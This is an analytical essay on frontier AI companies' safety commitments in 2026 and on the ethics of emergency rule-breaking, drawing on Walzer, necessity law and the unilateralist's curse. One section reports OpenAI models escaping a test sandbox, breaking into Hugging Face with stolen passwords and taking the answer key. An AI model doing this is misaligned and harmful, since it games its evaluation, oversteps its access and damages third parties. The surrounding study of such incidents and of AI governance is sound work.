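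Anthropic's two decisions that week also seem hard to reconcile. It had just argued that stopping alone is pointless if a less careful competitor carries on. Yet when a competitor replaced it at the Pentagon within hours, Anthropic still thought it had been right to refuse. The company evidently believes it shouldn't do some things even if somebody else will, and it would need to explain why building a model with uncontained catastrophic risks isn't one of them. Its best answer is probably that staying at the frontier lets it reduce those risks, whereas helping with surveillance would not reduce surveillance.

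### The limited release of Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, Axios reported. Anthropic withheld Mythos from public sale and gave access to a group of technology companies and other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

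Anthropic chose to limit the release of Mythos. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of its safety framework had dropped all references to cyber operations, so the company could have put Mythos on general sale without breaking a promise. The limited release is therefore better evidence of restraint than keeping to a previously announced limit would have been.

Anthropic's caution with Mythos also has commercial explanations, however. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and if a criminal had used Mythos to break into a bank, Anthropic's business would have suffered immediately. The danger also came from what the model could already do, so even an executive with no opinion about AGI would have had good reason to be careful with it.

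The US government soon imposed limits of its own, which Anthropic and OpenAI could not end by rewriting a policy. Anthropic suspended its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

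OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger model that it had not released had broken into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. According to Nolan, the models found a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the internet, then used stolen passwords and other weaknesses to get into Hugging Face and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and reported it to the police, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

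Several outside experts thought the models might have reached OpenAI's Critical level, at which the company had promised to halt development. One part of the definition covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. These models apparently had only the goal of doing well on a test, but people can reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face was well defended or the attack was new. By late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the models met the definition. Under its framework, the chief executive or a person they choose makes the final decision, though the board can reverse it.

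OpenAI shut down the unreleased model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. It also paused some of its training that summer and again in the autumn.

These pauses delayed OpenAI's most valuable products, so they are stronger evidence than a statement. They support the restraint view only weakly, because most followed incidents that would have alarmed any software company. OpenAI also chose when each pause ended. Without seeing its internal reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether it was following its own rule or deciding case by case.

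### The July statement and the September pledge

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on July 28, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, according to Mint Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The statement warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to help develop them.

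The statement didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later. Signing required almost no sacrifice from the companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A company trapped in a race might ask for tools that would make a later pause possible whether it was afraid of AI or only of its competitors, so the statement barely helps distinguish the restraint view from the incentives view.

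On September 12, Amodei asked for more in the essay calling for a slowdown that Altman, Musk and Hassabis welcomed. Berkowitz noted that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. By December, their companies had done quite different things.

Anthropic had promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and it announced new terms for them. However, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had started their review under the old terms. They had seen only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, though it did neither. They expected different terms in future.

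OpenAI promised evaluators the same access. It also put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The delay could be expensive, though companies also postpone share sales for ordinary financial reasons.

OpenAI's politics changed as well. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that the company had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some of the company's researchers had criticized.

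Google DeepMind joined the safety talks that OpenAI said it was already holding with Anthropic. Hassabis had earlier proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the government, that would begin with voluntary reviews of new models. Musk's endorsement did not commit his company to anything.

Amodei had mainly asked for a limit on how fast companies may improve their models, and none of these steps sets one. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing new models that autumn. Amodei had said that a joint limit would need government help, and an antitrust suit followed within days of the pledge. But any of the companies could have slowed down alone without breaking antitrust law. None did, which would be expected under either the incentives view or the race argument.

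### Staff who push, and three who lost their jobs

Curi attributes part of OpenAI's political change to its researchers. The best researchers are very scarce, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so they are free to criticize their employer and move to another. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep such people. Anthropic's researchers also complicated its later attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

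If many top researchers are afraid of what they are building, even a chief executive who cares only about winning has to take that fear seriously. But the researchers have this influence only while developers need them. It would weaken if AI took over most of their work, which they expect to happen.

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that this had damaged the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

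The Associated Press reported that the researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. He replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages to staff about the firings had discouraged open disagreement.

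Both sides could be partly right. A company can have good reasons to control how its staff share secrets, even with an evaluator it trusts. But three weeks earlier, Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may now be less frank with those evaluators. Neither account mentions AGI being near. Companies of all kinds fire people for mishandling information, so the case supports the incentives view, if it supports any.

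### METR's findings at Anthropic

Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and the company has changed its definition several times. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic revised this in April and again on July 8. The main test in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether the company observes or expects progress at double the fastest lasting rate it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automated research is largely responsible and likely that progress will accelerate further.

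Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' gains into one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times more effective each year. At twice that rate, training would become 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective in a year.

Under the July revision, Anthropic also would not count the threshold as reached if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by the same amount. The company said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had been hard to define. That explanation is believable, but a company that redefines a danger threshold while approaching it will attract suspicion even if every change is sensible.

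In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal but said the pace had not yet doubled. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a speedup of 1.97 rather than 2 would make training about 76 times more effective in a year instead of 81, a difference no one could measure reliably.

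METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying the speedup, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speedup to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the coming year.

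Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern for anyone who fears a race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would want the same redactions. The new arrangement at least let METR tell the public about them.

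Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, read its report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also quoted the filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

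The announcement did not require Anthropic to stop. The company's plan for this level includes thorough records of its AI development, ambitious security research and outside reviews of its risk reports. It would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors were safer.

These events count against one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. The company had argued that it would be more candid about thresholds if crossing them no longer risked a pause. Yet in August, with that risk gone, it still gave the public a more reassuring account than it gave in its private report. It announced the crossing three months later, after METR had published and while it was preparing to sell shares under laws that let investors sue over misleading statements. METR's publication or the planned share sale could have prompted the announcement, or Anthropic may have had better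 evidence by then.

The understatement fits the incentives view. The loosening view would explain it only if someone at Anthropic had softened the public wording because they believed the stakes were high, and nothing suggests that anyone did.

### A request to stop cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their AI had found, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

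In their joint statement of December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

The companies' leaders had asked for a slower pace in September but announced no pause when the government requested one. This is weak evidence of hypocrisy, because the NSA wanted to control particular discoveries, not slow AI in general. The NSA also has an interest in being able to break codes, so its advice isn't neutral. Goldwasser's reason is a version of the race argument, and it is fairly convincing here because everyone who uses encryption benefits if researchers find and repair its weaknesses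 before attackers do. The episode gives some support to the justification view and very little to the causal ones.

### What the limits cost and who could enforce them

| Act | What the company gave up | Who could end or enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly much more | Anthropic, despite government pressure to give way |
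| Limiting access to Mythos | General sales of its strongest model | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Weeks of work on its best models | OpenAI |
| Access for outside evaluators | Some secrecy | Each company, unless a contract or law requires it |
| Endorsing "Pacing the Frontier" | Almost nothing | Nobody, because it contained no limit |
| Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks of sales | The US government |

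Two of the most expensive voluntary acts, the Pentagon refusal and the limited release of Mythos, did not come from a catastrophic-risk framework. Nine months before announcing that it had reached the threshold for automated research, Anthropic dropped its written promise to pause. The frameworks alone were a poor guide to how these companies would behave. How careful they were seems to have depended more on what their leaders thought at the time.

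That makes enforcement by outsiders more important. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. They can still change a framework if they publish the new version and explain why. Both leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have written separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses its legal duties in California and Europe, while its Preparedness Framework covers internal practices that go beyond them. Separating the documents makes clear which duties are legal, but it may also leave the more ambitious promises hardest to enforce.

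The companies' leaders say they want stronger enforcement. Axios compared their proposals in the summer of 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a dangerous model immediately, much as aviation regulators can ground a plane. Altman preferred an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries and use access to frontier models as leverage. Either proposal would bind the companies more than any commitment they have written for themselves, but critics feared that such rules would protect the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff to comply.

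### Developers that doubt AGI

If belief in imminent transformative AI makes companies more careful, developers that don't share it are likely to promise less. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI, and compared talk of it to religion. That May, at a summit in Seoul, Mistral and fifteen other companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks by February 2025. Mistral missed the deadline, while OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks before the summit.

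That gives the restraint view some support, but Mistral also had fewer staff and weaker models than the American leaders, and so less reason to worry about catastrophe. Microsoft is a counterexample. It published a framework in February 2025, the same month that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as meaningless. But Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, so it had probably come to share some of OpenAI's worries.

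The comparison is also unfair to developers who believe transformative AI is imminent, because a count of broken or weakened promises would make the most skeptical developer, Mistral, look the most reliable. Mistral had never promised to pause, so it had no such promise to weaken. Even after its revision, Anthropic was committed to regular risk reports and outside review, and Mistral had not voluntarily made either commitment.

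## When an emergency justifies breaking a rule

Philosophers and judges have worked out in some detail what people may do in an emergency, and they mostly agree that a nearby danger isn't enough to justify breaking a rule. Even if the most alarming forecasts are right and somebody will build AI that can escape human control within three years, that alone wouldn't make it right for a company to pirate books or break the law on deals between competitors.

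### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer considers Britain's decision in late 1940 to bomb German cities. Soldiers may not normally attack civilians, however just their cause. Walzer thinks they may do so only in a supreme emergency, a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people. Losing a province is not horrifying enough to qualify, even if it will happen tomorrow. A massacre that might happen in twenty years does not qualify either, because there is still time to prevent it some other way.

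Walzer concludes, with some hesitation, that Britain passed both tests from the fall of France in the summer of 1940 until the summer of 1942. German armies were winning everywhere, and bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany itself. Those bombers could rarely hit a target smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it.

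In July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Soviet resistance and American help had opened up other ways to win. Britain went on bombing cities anyway. In February 1945, with the war almost won, Allied bombers killed about 25,000 people in Dresden. Walzer condemns these later raids, which killed most of the roughly 300,000 Germans who died in the bombing. Defenders of the raids said they would end the war sooner and save lives overall, but Walzer doesn't think that justifies killing civilians on purpose. The bombing continued after the danger that had justified it had passed, as did work on the atomic bomb after Germany dropped out of the race.

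Walzer also rejects what he calls the sliding scale, on which people may break more rules the more just their cause is. Nearly everyone who fights a war thinks their cause is just, so the scale would gradually weaken the rules until little was left of them. A developer reasons this way if it feels entitled to cut corners because it considers itself more responsible than its rivals. Walzer would have it keep every rule until disaster is very close and, if it then breaks one, admit that doing so was still wrong.

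Human extinction passes his test of horror. Whether it is close enough depends on whose forecast one accepts. Christiano's three years might qualify, but the expert panel's median date of 2050 would not. The evidence also differs in kind, because Germany had already conquered France by 1940, while an AI takeover is still a prediction that reasonable people dispute.

### Who may claim the exception

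One difficulty is that the threshold for breaking a rule tends to move. C.A.J. Coady points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* that Walzer once set it much lower. Walzer's examples in a 1973 article included a good politician who bribes a corrupt ward boss to win an election. Walzer later thought that only a threat to a whole community's survival was enough.

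Coady's best-known objection is about who gets to use the exception. Crooked Timber's *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception* introduces his 2004 paper as a problem for anyone who accepts Walzer's exception but condemns all terrorism. If Britain could kill civilians to save itself, a persecuted people without a state presumably could too. Coady thought it safer to allow the exception to nobody. Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, argues instead that the exception can justify terrorism against innocent people. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's doctrine as "tightly cabined" and consistent with the special value Walzer gives to political communities.

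AI companies would face an acute version of this problem. If Anthropic may break a rule because it fears what OpenAI or a Chinese company would do with AGI, they may break the same rule because they fear Anthropic. Lund's defense doesn't help AI companies much, because a company isn't a political community and nobody elected it to protect one.

The philosopher Daniel Statman observed in 2006 that in the standard examples, a hostile enemy threatens a whole community, and the people who suffer from the emergency measures belong to the enemy's side. Counting lives can't explain why the victims must be on the enemy's side, because it would also permit killing neutral bystanders whenever that saved more people. Blame can't explain it either, since German children were no more to blame for the war than Swiss children. The cases involving AI companies look even harder to justify, because the novelists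 whose books Anthropic copied and the families who live near xAI's turbines don't threaten anyone.

Brian Orend proposes that killing civilians in a supreme emergency is wrong but excusable, like a man terrified of a murderer grabbing a bystander as a shield. Primoratz (2011) replies in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that governments don't decide this way. British leaders discussed the bombing of German cities in committees and weighed the alternatives, and they would have sent out anyone who panicked. AI companies also make their decisions in meetings, so they can't use panic as an excuse either.

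But copying a book is far less serious than bombing a city, so a smaller emergency might justify it. Criminal law has a standard for ordinary rules as well as grave ones.

### Necessity as a legal defense

In 1884 Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens were adrift in a lifeboat in the South Atlantic with another sailor and a sick cabin boy, Richard Parker. After nearly three weeks, they killed Parker and ate him. A ship rescued the three men four days later. The jury found that they would probably have starved otherwise, but in *R v Dudley and Stephens* the English judges still held them guilty of murder. Lord Coleridge, the chief justice, objected that a defense of necessity would let the person who benefits from a killing decide whether it was necessary. The Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison.

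American law is more flexible about lesser crimes. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, deals with the subject in section 3.02. People may break a law if they believe this is necessary to avoid some harm, provided that:

- the harm they avoid is greater than the harm the law is meant to prevent;
- no other part of the law already deals with the situation;
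- the legislature has not plainly chosen to rule this justification out.

The code doesn't explicitly require the danger to be imminent, but it is hard to show that an act was necessary when the danger is years away. The code also limits the defense for people who recklessly or negligently created the emergency, which should concern a company that cites a race it helped to start.

Federal courts do require imminence. Their usual test appears in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a ruling by the appeals court for the western states. In 1989 thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, and splashed fake blood on the walls to protest American involvement in El Salvador. Three of them appealed against their convictions, arguing that they had acted to prevent further bloodshed there. The court listed four conditions and required all of them:

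1. The defendants faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one.
2. They acted to prevent imminent harm.
3. They reasonably expected their conduct to avert that harm directly.
4. They had no legal alternative to breaking the law.

Schwartz writes in the University of Chicago Law Review that American jurisdictions don't share a single definition, but that this one is typical of federal law. Defendants have to prove these conditions to the jury. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, adds an optional condition that the defendant surrendered to the authorities as soon as it was safe.

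The protesters' necessity defense failed because using fake blood in a protest in Tucson could save lives in El Salvador only if Congress then changed its policy. They could also have petitioned Congress, which the judges considered a legal alternative however unlikely it was to succeed. But the judges wouldn't expect a prisoner in a burning jail to wait in his cell because someone might conceivably rescue him. A company that appeals to necessity has to show that its position is more like the prisoner's than the protesters'.

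### Whether to trust your own sums

All these tests require someone to estimate dangers and compare harms, and that person often stands to gain from one answer. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people should distrust their own conclusions in this situation. He thinks humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. He calls this "corrupted hardware". His remedy is a rule that, for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power, even when that would benefit the tribe.

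The rule makes sense because breaking it can seem beneficial when it isn't. Suppose a manager has 1,000 tempting chances to break it, and doing so would really do good in 50 of them. The manager recognizes 45 of those 50, but ambition makes a fifth of the other 950 look good too, which adds 190 mistakes. Breaking the rule therefore seems right 235 times but is right in only 45 of them, or 19%. Even an intelligent and sincere manager could do better by following the rule.

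Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the familiar fact that people overrate plans that benefit them, not on his evolutionary story, which is speculative. He also insists that the argument is still consequentialist, meaning that he judges acts by their results. He wouldn't expect a well-designed AI with accurate estimates and no lust for power to need the same rule.

Karnofsky (2022) raises a related worry from inside effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, he argues that maximizing one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists disagree about what "good" is, including whether a larger future population would be better or worse. It is also unclear whether maximizing good requires them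 to keep promises, or to be honest when a lie would raise more money for charity. Karnofsky thinks that if only 20% of them decided it doesn't, the movement would become unusually dishonest, and the other 80% might find it harder to stay honest.

Defenders of maximizing can say that good reasoning would take all this into account and recommend honesty. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make this case convincingly enough to keep a whole community honest. He thought most effective altruists behaved well because they didn't take their ideas to extremes. One reader objected that the stronger pressure was toward moderation, since people want to be liked and to lead normal lives, and that the movement risked forgetting the value of maximizing.

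### FTX

Ten weeks after Karnofsky's essay, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous effective altruist in business and had promised to give away nearly everything he earned. He had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

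Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, thought the only moral rule that mattered was to maximize utility, and rejected the usual utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing. In 2022, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that, with some qualifications, he would keep taking a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, but after ten of them the chance that anything is left is about 0.12%.

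It is less clear that the philosophy caused the fraud. Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors and hoping for a lighter sentence. After the collapse, Bankman-Fried told the journalist Kelsey Piper that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front. The financier Bernard Madoff stole more without any theory about the greater good. FTX is better evidence for Yudkowsky's narrower point, because Bankman-Fried estimated odds for a living and still badly misjudged a risk that was making him rich.

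FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. The bankruptcy managers later sold those shares for more than $1.3 billion, which helped repay most customers the 2022 dollar value of their holdings. The judge did not accept the expected repayment as an excuse, comparing Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas and wins. By the same reasoning, producing a cure for cancer would not excuse an AI developer that broke the law without good reason to expect the cure.

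Bankman-Fried's case shows that warnings from within a movement may not be enough. Karnofsky wrote afterward that he would make the reassuring part of his essay much less reassuring. The case can't show the effects of believing that a new age is about to begin, because Bankman-Fried didn't say that one was.

### Five companies and one mistake

Even people without any bias can cause harm if each of them is free to act alone. Suppose five companies are each considering a step that would in fact be harmful, such as publishing a dangerous method. Each studies the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the step is good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

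1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If ten companies are each right 90% of the time, the chance that at least one makes a mistake is about 65%. The most optimistic company's judgment decides the outcome for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. They recommend that anyone in this position take into account that others with similar information have held back. If five such companies voted and followed the majority, the chance of a mistake would be below 1%.

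These figures assume that the companies make their mistakes independently. Staff at AI companies read the same forecasts and often move between companies, so they may all make the same mistake, in which case a vote helps much less.

The same arithmetic applies when one company can block something good. If a slowdown would be beneficial but needs all five companies to agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the slowdown has a 41% chance of failing. Because inaction can also be a mistake, the curse suggests that no single company should be able to decide for everyone, whether by going ahead or by refusing to stop.

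### When keeping the rule is the disaster

Consequentialists reply that a rule with no exceptions can also be disastrous. In 1940 Chiune Sugihara, the Japanese consul in Kaunas, Lithuania, asked his government for permission to issue visas to Jewish refugees who didn't meet its requirements. It refused, but he wrote thousands of visas anyway. Many of the recipients would otherwise have died, and few people today think he should have obeyed.

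Absolute rules are also difficult to apply to risks. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories containing such rules are in danger of becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when the outcome is uncertain. For example, a rule never to expose a stranger to any risk of death would ban driving. We could set the limit at one in a million, but then two trips that each carry a risk of 0.6 in a million would be allowed separately but not together. Häggström similarly says that even crossing a street has some minuscule chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe.

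Yudkowsky accepts part of this reply. He thinks it is a dodge to refuse to answer when a philosopher asks whether to kill one person to save five, since we can be forced to make such choices in real life. Consequentialists can also build the exception into the rule. Coady (2018), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, credits Peter Singer with suggesting a utilitarian version of Walzer's threshold, but adds that rule utilitarians usually allow exceptions well short of a supreme emergency.

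How large the benefit must be depends on how reliable the person judging it is. The manager in the earlier example was right 45 times and wrong 190 times. If every good breach brings a benefit B and every bad one does harm C, breaking the rule when it seems right does more good than harm on average only if:

45 × B > 190 × C, or B > 4.2 × C

Someone who expects AI to decide humanity's future may reply that B is enormous. But by Bostrom's arithmetic, C is just as large when the rule protects against catastrophe. The high stakes then cancel out, and the answer depends on the manager's record, which is poor. The stakes don't cancel out when a mistaken breach would cost only money, so the reply is stronger for ordinary rules than for safety rules, though a company in a hurry would mostly want to use it against safety rules.

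Saunders suggests that a developer taking a serious risk with other people's lives might need benefits about ten times the harms, along with a review by people who have no stake in the answer. He began to work out his principles at OpenAI during a discussion of its first Preparedness Framework. A senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release a model at the Critical risk level. The question was fair, since an absolute ban on such releases could conceivably be a mistake. But under the framework the chief executive would still have made the main decision about whether a model was safe enough, and Lord Coleridge objected in 1884 to letting the person who benefits from an act judge whether it is necessary.

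Sugihara's case suggests what a good exception looks like. He asked for permission first, the people he helped were in grave danger, a visa helped them directly, and he gained nothing from it.

### Pirated books

The disputes over books and over a joint slowdown are civil cases, so the necessity defense is useful here as a moral checklist but not for predicting who would win in court.

Anthropic's pirated library fails most of the conditions. Even if the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, so that the choice of evils favors the company, no catastrophe in 2021 was close enough for a few months' delay in collecting books to matter. The link between the books and preventing a catastrophe was also very indirect. The books had to improve a model, the model had to win customers, the customers had to give Anthropic influence, and Anthropic had to use that influence to make others more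 careful. The protesters in Tucson relied on a shorter chain, since they needed only Congress to change its mind.

Anthropic most clearly fails the condition on lawful alternatives, because the books were for sale. According to *The “Reasonable Alternative” Prong* (2020), a defendant must show that no reasonable alternative was available. Even if a young company couldn't have afforded seven million books, Anthropic could have bought fewer, used older ones whose copyright had expired, or raised more money first. Its need for cheap text was also much less desperate than the need in *Schoon*'s example, where someone lost in the woods steals food from a cabin to survive.

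Even real necessity wouldn't have excused Anthropic from paying for the books. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a ship's crew had kept their vessel tied to a dock during a violent storm. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought they had acted sensibly but still made the ship's owners pay for the damage to the dock. If saving the world had really required taking the books, Anthropic should have told the authors and offered to pay them as soon as it could, but it paid only after they had sued.

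### An agreement to slow down

The slowdown the companies discussed in September 2026 is a much stronger candidate. It would reduce the danger directly, at least if all the main developers took part. The harm was also closer, since Amodei feared a disaster within six to twelve months and the attack on Hugging Face had already happened.

The companies' judgment also deserves somewhat more trust here, because several of them would have to make the same mistake. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly favoring a slowdown, the chance that all five did would be one in 100,000. The true chance is surely much higher, because they would all save money by racing less and so share a motive to make that mistake.

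The case for breaking the rule is again weak mainly because the companies have lawful alternatives. Each company can slow down alone, though that may not avert much harm if the others carry on. The companies can also ask the government for permission, and officials can act quickly when they want to. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would aim to answer within seven days when companies asked whether a joint project against Covid-19 would violate antitrust law.

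In 2026 officials were much less sympathetic. Under the reasoning in *Schoon*, companies that dislike a policy can always petition Congress, so officials' lack of sympathy wouldn't excuse breaking a rule. The Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers' ban on competitive bidding also makes it hard to argue that Congress allowed for this exception. But if a catastrophe were six months away and Congress needed two years to act, the companies would be in much the same position as the prisoner who escapes a burning jail.

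The companies would then have a serious moral case for a limited agreement, even if they lost in court. But they would need to have asked for a waiver, shown the government their evidence, and published the terms so that anyone could see they were limiting dangerous development rather than fixing prices. Amodei's request for a narrow waiver was a step toward meeting these conditions. A company that adopted a binding limit before the government answered its request would have a weaker case.
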